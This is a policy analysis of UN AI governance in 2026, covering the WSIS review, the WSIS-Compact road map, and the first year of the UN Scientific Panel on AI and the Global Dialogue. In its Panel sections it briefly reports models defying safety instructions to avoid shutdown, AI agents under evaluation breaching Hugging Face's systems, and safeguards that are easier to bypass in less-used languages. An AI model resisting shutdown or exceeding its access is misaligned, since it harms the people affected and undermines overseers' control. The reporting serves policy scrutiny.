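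The four paragraphs on AI create no WSIS body for the subject. In paragraph 84, governments note the Compact's approaches to AI governance. In paragraph 85, they encourage partnerships to give developing countries better access to training, open models and computing power. In paragraph 86, they ask the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, a coordinating group of UN agencies, to map the UN's capacity-building work. They note the Panel and welcome the Dialogue in paragraph 87.

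Governments thus used the WSIS review to acknowledge arrangements they had already made under the Compact. They did not adopt an EU proposal that the Dialogue should take account of the Internet Governance Forum's conclusions. In paragraph 100, they made that request of UNGIS, the CSTD, the WSIS Forum and UN entities in general, but did not name the Dialogue. The Internet Governance Forum can send its conclusions to the Dialogue, but the Dialogue's co-chairs are not required to consider them.

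### Two coordinating groups

Coherence depends on coordination between agencies, and the UN has two groups with similar tasks. UNGIS, on the WSIS side, has 31 members and 20 observers, according to its slides for the CSTD (UNGIS, 2026). The Working Group on Digital Technologies, set up in 2025, coordinates work on the Compact.

The Working Group and UNGIS share much of their leadership. The ITU and ODET lead the Working Group, with UNESCO and ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, as co-chairs. The ITU, UNESCO and ESCWA are also vice-chairs of UNGIS, and they formed the small group that began drafting the joint road map, according to a meeting summary from UNGIS (2026). ODET attended that February 2026 meeting but has no leadership post in UNGIS.

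This overlap makes open conflict between the groups less likely, because the same officials can carry information from one to the other. It also makes it harder to explain why the UN needs both. Their records are duplicated too. The ITU runs the WSIS stocktaking database, ODET runs a Digital Cooperation Portal for the Compact, and UNGIS keeps a repository of its members' projects, with the stated aim of avoiding duplication. An agency could reasonably enter the same digital skills project in all three.

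Resolution 80/173 does not mention merging the two processes or even giving them a joint secretariat, which would be the obvious remedies. It invites UNGIS to expand its membership without naming candidates, although the zero draft had named ODET, the UN human rights office and UN Women.

### The draft road map and its critics

UNGIS had only a few months to write the road map because the CSTD needed it a month before its April session. Members and observers had two weeks to comment on the draft. UNGIS's seven-page *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) mostly lists the relevant bodies, with a line or two on what each can contribute, and gives a timeline of meetings and reports. It sets no targets for the commitments themselves, such as how many people should gain access to the Internet or to AI training by a given date.

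In the draft, UNGIS links AI governance, human rights and ethics to five WSIS action lines: infrastructure, security, the legal and policy environment, ethics, and international cooperation. Several agencies share responsibility for these action lines, so integration would still have left AI without a lead agency.

The CSTD discussed the draft on 21 April 2026. An automatic transcript, the CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026), records broad agreement that the draft was a useful start but needed more substance. Switzerland asked for a "2.0 version" with detailed timelines, clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes, and for closer cooperation between UNGIS and the Working Group. The United Kingdom wanted an analysis of opportunities and challenges, with plans to address them. Austria said the separate road maps for each action line should identify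 the matching Compact commitments and any overlaps.

Italy, speaking for the EU, called for a move "from mapping to implementation". It also said work on the Compact should be firmly anchored in the WSIS architecture, a position close to the EU's earlier one on integration.

Portugal, itself an EU member, was more critical. It thought the draft went beyond the agreed language in places and gave parts of the WSIS framework too central a role. A comparison with resolution 80/173 mostly supports this. UNGIS wrote that member states had reaffirmed WSIS as "the primary global framework guiding digital cooperation". In paragraph 18 of the resolution, governments made a much narrower statement, calling the action lines the main framework for putting the WSIS vision into practice. UNGIS also cited both resolutions for the CSTD's role in reviewing the Compact and for the "strongest possible" convergence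 between the two processes, but that phrase appears only in the ECOSOC resolution, not the Assembly's.

Portugal also wanted the draft to trace the action lines to the Geneva Plan of Action and not confuse them with the Tunis Agenda. This complaint is weaker, because governments named both texts as the source in paragraph 111 of resolution 80/173.

The ITU interprets the resolution much as UNGIS does. In a report, it told its governing council that the Assembly had reaffirmed WSIS as the UN's core framework for inclusive digital development. The two interpretations are probably not independent, since the ITU is the secretariat of UNGIS.

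ODET had called the road map redundant a few months earlier, but now described the draft as an excellent basis for further work. It asked UNGIS to look beyond the WSIS bodies, for instance to the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation in New York. It also noted that the timeline included the 2026 Dialogue in Geneva but omitted the 2027 Dialogue in New York. This was a serious gap, because it is the New York co-chairs who must seek common understandings among governments. APC complained that the draft said too little about human rights bodies, UN Women and the national and regional offshoots of the Internet Governance Forum.

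### What the CSTD and ECOSOC decided

The CSTD welcomed the road map and asked UNGIS to develop it further with the action-line agencies. The summary of the CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) still calls it a road map "to integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture, four months after the Assembly dropped that aim.

On 21 July, ECOSOC (2026) adopted the CSTD's draft as resolution 2026/13. The resolution "takes note" of the "first version" of the road map, without approving it, and calls on UNGIS to report every year on updated versions with "detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets". This wording closely follows Switzerland's statement in April, and the request for an analysis of opportunities and challenges follows the United Kingdom's. Switzerland was well placed to influence the text because it was one of the two countries that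 led the informal consultations on it.

ECOSOC also gave the WSIS bodies back some of the influence they had lost in December. It reaffirmed the CSTD's role in "the follow-up and review process of the Global Digital Compact" and encouraged the action-line agencies to align new work with the Compact. These provisions entitle the CSTD to examine how agencies are carrying out the Compact, but the Assembly's decision to conduct the main review itself still stands.

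The new reporting duties are a modest improvement. If UNGIS names a responsible agency and a date for each task, governments can see which agencies are late. However, ECOSOC provided no extra money, and UNGIS has no authority to make an agency meet a target.

### One commitment in both systems: AI capacity-building

AI capacity-building shows how the arrangement works. In the Compact, governments promised to help developing countries gain AI skills and access to the technology. On the Compact side, the Working Group on Digital Technologies tracks such commitments through the implementation map, and agencies report on their own contributions. The ITU, for example, included AI capacity-building in its August 2025 account of its work on the Compact, according to CADE's *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation* (2025).

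On the WSIS side, the draft road map links skills to a set of action lines that includes capacity-building (C4), but links AI governance to a set that omits it. A course that teaches officials to regulate AI could therefore belong under either skills or AI governance.

The zero draft would have had the Secretary-General set up an AI research programme and a fellowship for government officials. The EU entered two reservations in this part of the text, probably on those two requests. In the final version, governments gave the task to the Inter-Agency Working Group and put a step before it. Under paragraph 86, the group must:

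1. map existing UN work on AI capacity-building, in consultation with the action-line agencies
2. identify potential gaps
3. address them, including through the fellowship and research programmes
4. report to the first Dialogue, in July 2026

Starting with a mapping is sensible when many agencies already offer training. But governments adopted the resolution less than seven months before the Dialogue, and the group had to rely on existing UN capacities, so it was much more likely to complete a mapping in that time than to have a fellowship programme working.

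It is unclear whether the group presented its findings at the Dialogue. ECOSOC's resolution two weeks later encourages partnerships on AI capacity-building without mentioning the mapping, but the CSTD had drafted the text in April, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

Governments sent the financing study, the action-line road maps and the review of digital indicators to the CSTD, but they sent the AI mapping to the Dialogue, a new body that came out of the Compact. Even in a resolution about WSIS, then, they treated a Compact body as the natural place to discuss AI.

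### The deadlines ahead

In 2027 several of these tasks fall due within a few months of each other:

- From 19 to 23 April, the CSTD is due to receive the action-line road maps, an updated joint road map and the review of indicators. It will also hear from an ITU-led task force on financing, which resolution 80/173 created after a request from the Group of 77.
- The second Dialogue meets in New York.
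- The Assembly holds its high-level review of the Compact during the session that opens in September. In paragraph 125 of resolution 80/173, governments encourage that meeting to consider progress on coherence with WSIS.

ECOSOC will also review its subsidiary bodies in 2027, according to IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF*. One of them is the CSTD, which supporters of integration wanted to put in charge of the Compact, so its own role could be revised that year.

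Governments will review the Sustainable Development Goals in 2030. Resolution 80/173 will serve as an input, and the Assembly is supposed to take the results of the joint road map into account. The next high-level review of WSIS itself is in 2035. Governments that want to move AI governance into the WSIS framework before then will have to use the Compact's 2027 review or ordinary resolutions.

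## The Panel and the Dialogue in their first year, 2026

The Panel was the first of the new bodies to start work. Guterres's call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's FAQ on the Panel. ODET, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men to the General Assembly.

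### The vote on the members

Governments had created the Panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the list of proposed members came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote.

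The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

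The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the Panel's terms, which do not allow its members to set rules or even recommend them. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Governments could nominate candidates, but could then only accept or reject a finished list of 40.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative alleged that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a potential conflict of interest. Because Ukraine could not reject one candidate separately, it abstained on all 40.

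Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain came closest to answering the American argument about sovereignty when it said that AI makes countries dependent on one another, so no state can build the necessary governance alone. The United Kingdom backed the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

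### What the Panel found and what it left open

On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. The UN (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Its members cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. They found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and described laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Governments and companies use over 40 types of governance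 instrument but rarely measure whether they work.

Much of the report is about inequality between countries. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models. Language contributes to the inequality. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

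The members also listed questions they could not yet answer with confidence: whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to gains across the economy, how AI would affect employment, and how much it would help non-state groups make biological weapons. They left out military AI, as the resolution required. The report reflects "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point.

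*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. But the Panel came close to a recommendation when it described the existing venues for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and a UN platform as "one promising option". This was a mild endorsement of the kind of forum that the Panel's own founding resolution had set up. The Panel's list of existing venues includes the AI for Good summit but not the WSIS Forum or the Internet Governance Forum.

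A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that it was still unclear how the Panel's independence was "understood, secured and demonstrated". The UN answers that members disclose their interests and that nobody at the UN reviews their findings. But ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO, even though governments had cut all three bodies from the draft resolution. All three also have their own AI programmes, which the Panel may one day have to assess.

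Funding caused further trouble in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not show that donors had influenced any finding, but without criteria for vetting donors, the UN has no agreed standard for answering the allegation.

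### The thematic briefs

The resolution gave the Panel no procedure for urgent warnings, so the members used thematic briefs instead. They published the first on 21 September, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had been present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

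Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. The criticism is partly fair. The Panel said the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But it gave more weight to training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The critics also asked why the Panel had picked this incident first. Published procedures of the kind the United Kingdom had requested could have explained the choice.

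The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* followed in November. It reported the Panel's findings that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, for instance through specialised tools for health and agriculture, and that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some less-used languages. In February, China had asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

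### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, their summary gives a total of more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Other figures range from 2,200 participants in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to over 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

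The co-chairs grouped the resolution's seven topics into four clusters, and a government and a stakeholder representative jointly chaired the discussion of each:

- opportunities and implications of AI
- bridging AI divides, including capacity-building and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including compatibility between approaches to governance
- human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight

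In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The clusters and a closing exchange between forums avoided the worst of this, but the list of national speakers still ran over into the second afternoon.

The United States attended the Geneva meeting despite its objections, but sent no senior figure. In February, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In Geneva, Katie Strickland, another White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and AI that preserves liberty.

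In a statement on behalf of all EU members, the European Commission's Roberto Viola welcomed the first meeting of the whole UN membership devoted to AI governance (EU, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). According to Tanner and colleagues, he also argued that governments need reliable scientific evidence from an independent source and should not compete by weakening their rules.

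China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on AI divides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). Developing countries prioritised access and capacity. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wanted governments to carry out existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress (South Centre, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

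The Dialogue took place in the same week as the WSIS Forum (6 to 10 July) and the AI for Good summit (7 to 10 July). All three were in session on the Dialogue's second day, so a delegation of two or three people had to choose between them. The WSIS Forum concentrated on road maps for the action lines, new indicators and the reporting cycle. WSIS also came up in the Dialogue. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, one panellist urged delegates to learn from two decades of Internet governance and invited them to the Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi.

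### The co-chairs' summary and the use of outside input

López and Tammsaar saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
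3. Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life cycle of AI.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none had to approve them.

Beforehand, the co-chairs had received 1,532 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. One of the four areas of convergence is devoted to capacity-building, but none mentions the safety of AI systems, although safety had a cluster. This gives civil society groups some reason to doubt how much their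 submissions counted. The co-chairs may have left safety out because they found less agreement on it, but the four areas alone do not show the reason.

The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI met the deadline governments had set in the WSIS review, presenting its mapping of capacity-building on 7 July. It found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 initiatives involved more than one entity. Training was comparatively scarce. The group also launched an improved UN AI Resource Hub, a database with a page listing fellowships and courses. The hub makes existing offers easier to find but does not address the gaps, which governments had also asked the group to do.

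### Does the Panel repeat the International AI Safety Report?

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, five months before the Panel's preliminary report.

| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Began with the governments at the Bletchley summit |
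| Authorship | 40 members appointed by the Assembly, from all five UN regions | Independent experts, with an advisory panel that includes country representatives |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, including its economic and cultural effects | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways of managing the risks |
| Audience | All UN member states, through the Dialogue | Policymakers, especially in countries that take part in the AI summits |

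The two overlap most on advanced AI. A central theme of the preliminary report is the "evidence dilemma", for which the Panel cites the Safety Report. Governments need evidence before they act, but may have to wait too long for it. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that the two reports covered many of the same risks, including biosecurity, cyberattacks and disruption of the labour market. Neither publication makes policy recommendations. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the Safety Report's purpose as synthesising evidence for policymakers, which is close to the Panel's purpose.

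The UN replies that the Panel is the first global scientific body devoted to AI and that, "unlike one-off reports", it provides continuing assessments. Continuing assessments do not distinguish it from the Safety Report, which has already had a second edition. The Panel's wider scope is a better defence, since its work on languages and national capacity goes beyond the Safety Report's main concerns. Governments that had no part in the AI summits also helped to appoint the Panel's members.

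Whether this justifies a second body depends on what the Panel does next. Its brief on the OpenAI incident could have appeared in the Safety Report, but its brief on capacity-building is much more distinctive. Sharing a chair makes it easier to divide the work, but gives governments less of a second opinion on the most disputed risks. In June, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies must balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. So far, the Panel's advantage over the Safety Report is mainly its political legitimacy.

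### Does the Dialogue repeat other forums?

The closest precedent was the ITU's own AI Governance Dialogue, held in the same city on 10 July 2025 during the AI for Good summit. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reported that ministers and more than ten thousand other participants had attended, from around 170 countries. The co-chairs' summary, the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", was also their own and not a negotiated text. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered the summary as an input to the UN meeting.

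The Geneva Dialogue was therefore new mainly because it was part of a longer process. It had a mandate from the Assembly and a report from the Panel, and it feeds into the Compact's 2027 review. The ITU kept a large role, since it and UNESCO coordinated the first Dialogue.

The ITU then launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, together with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce. The Commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and technology executives, and first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, a problem WSIS has worked on since 2003.

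To justify the Dialogue alongside the AI summits, the G7 and the OECD, the UN points to its universal membership. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had found that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading initiatives outside the UN. If all 163 delegations in Geneva came from UN member states, at least 88 of the 118 must have attended. The UN also says, in its answers to questions about the Dialogue, that the meeting connects existing efforts and does not compete with them.

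It is fair to question how much such a broad meeting can agree on. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared the statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. It also found little common ground on basic principles and identified universal access to AI as the only theme likely to produce commitments. These findings cast doubt on the co-chairs' third area of convergence. But Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the Group's silence does not prove that all its members reject a human rights approach.

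A smaller forum can be more specific. At their June summit in Évian, G7 leaders committed to safety by design and to AI systems suited to a child's age, while the Dialogue's co-chairs could say only that children need protection. But the G7 leaders did not mention their own Hiroshima process on AI, so a small membership does not guarantee continuity. The case for the Dialogue is strongest on access and capacity, because most of the countries that need help with these are outside the G7 and the OECD.

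### China's separate organisation

China supports the UN bodies but is also setting up its own international AI organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by August 2026, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

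The organisation could duplicate the Dialogue's work on capacity-building, and with a permanent headquarters it might move faster. But it has far fewer members, and the United States is unlikely to join. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories after a meeting in June. El Salvador joined Pax Silica shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Countries evidently do not regard these groups as alternatives to the UN, but the time and money they spend on them could leave less for the UN.

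### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They have less than seven months to prepare, compared with eight months for the Geneva Dialogue.

Their task is also harder. The UN describes the Dialogue as "not a negotiating forum", which was true of Geneva. But in New York the co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings", which the United States has already called unnecessary. An AI summit in Switzerland, also due in 2027, will compete for ministers' attention. South Korea hosted an AI summit in 2024 and took part in the Évian discussions, so Cha's government at least knows the smaller forums well.

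Governments have not decided how long the Dialogue will last. The UN calls it a recurring annual meeting, but participants in the Brookings discussion noted that its current mandate covers only one more session. Governments could extend the mandate at the Compact's review.

By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General, because Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. The change should not disrupt the formal arrangements much, since the Assembly's president appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs and the current Panel serves until February 2029. Guterres's own initiatives are more vulnerable. In Geneva he announced a child safety pledge and a network for AI capacity-building, and again pressed for a global fund for AI. His successor will decide how hard to pursue these initiatives and who leads ODET.
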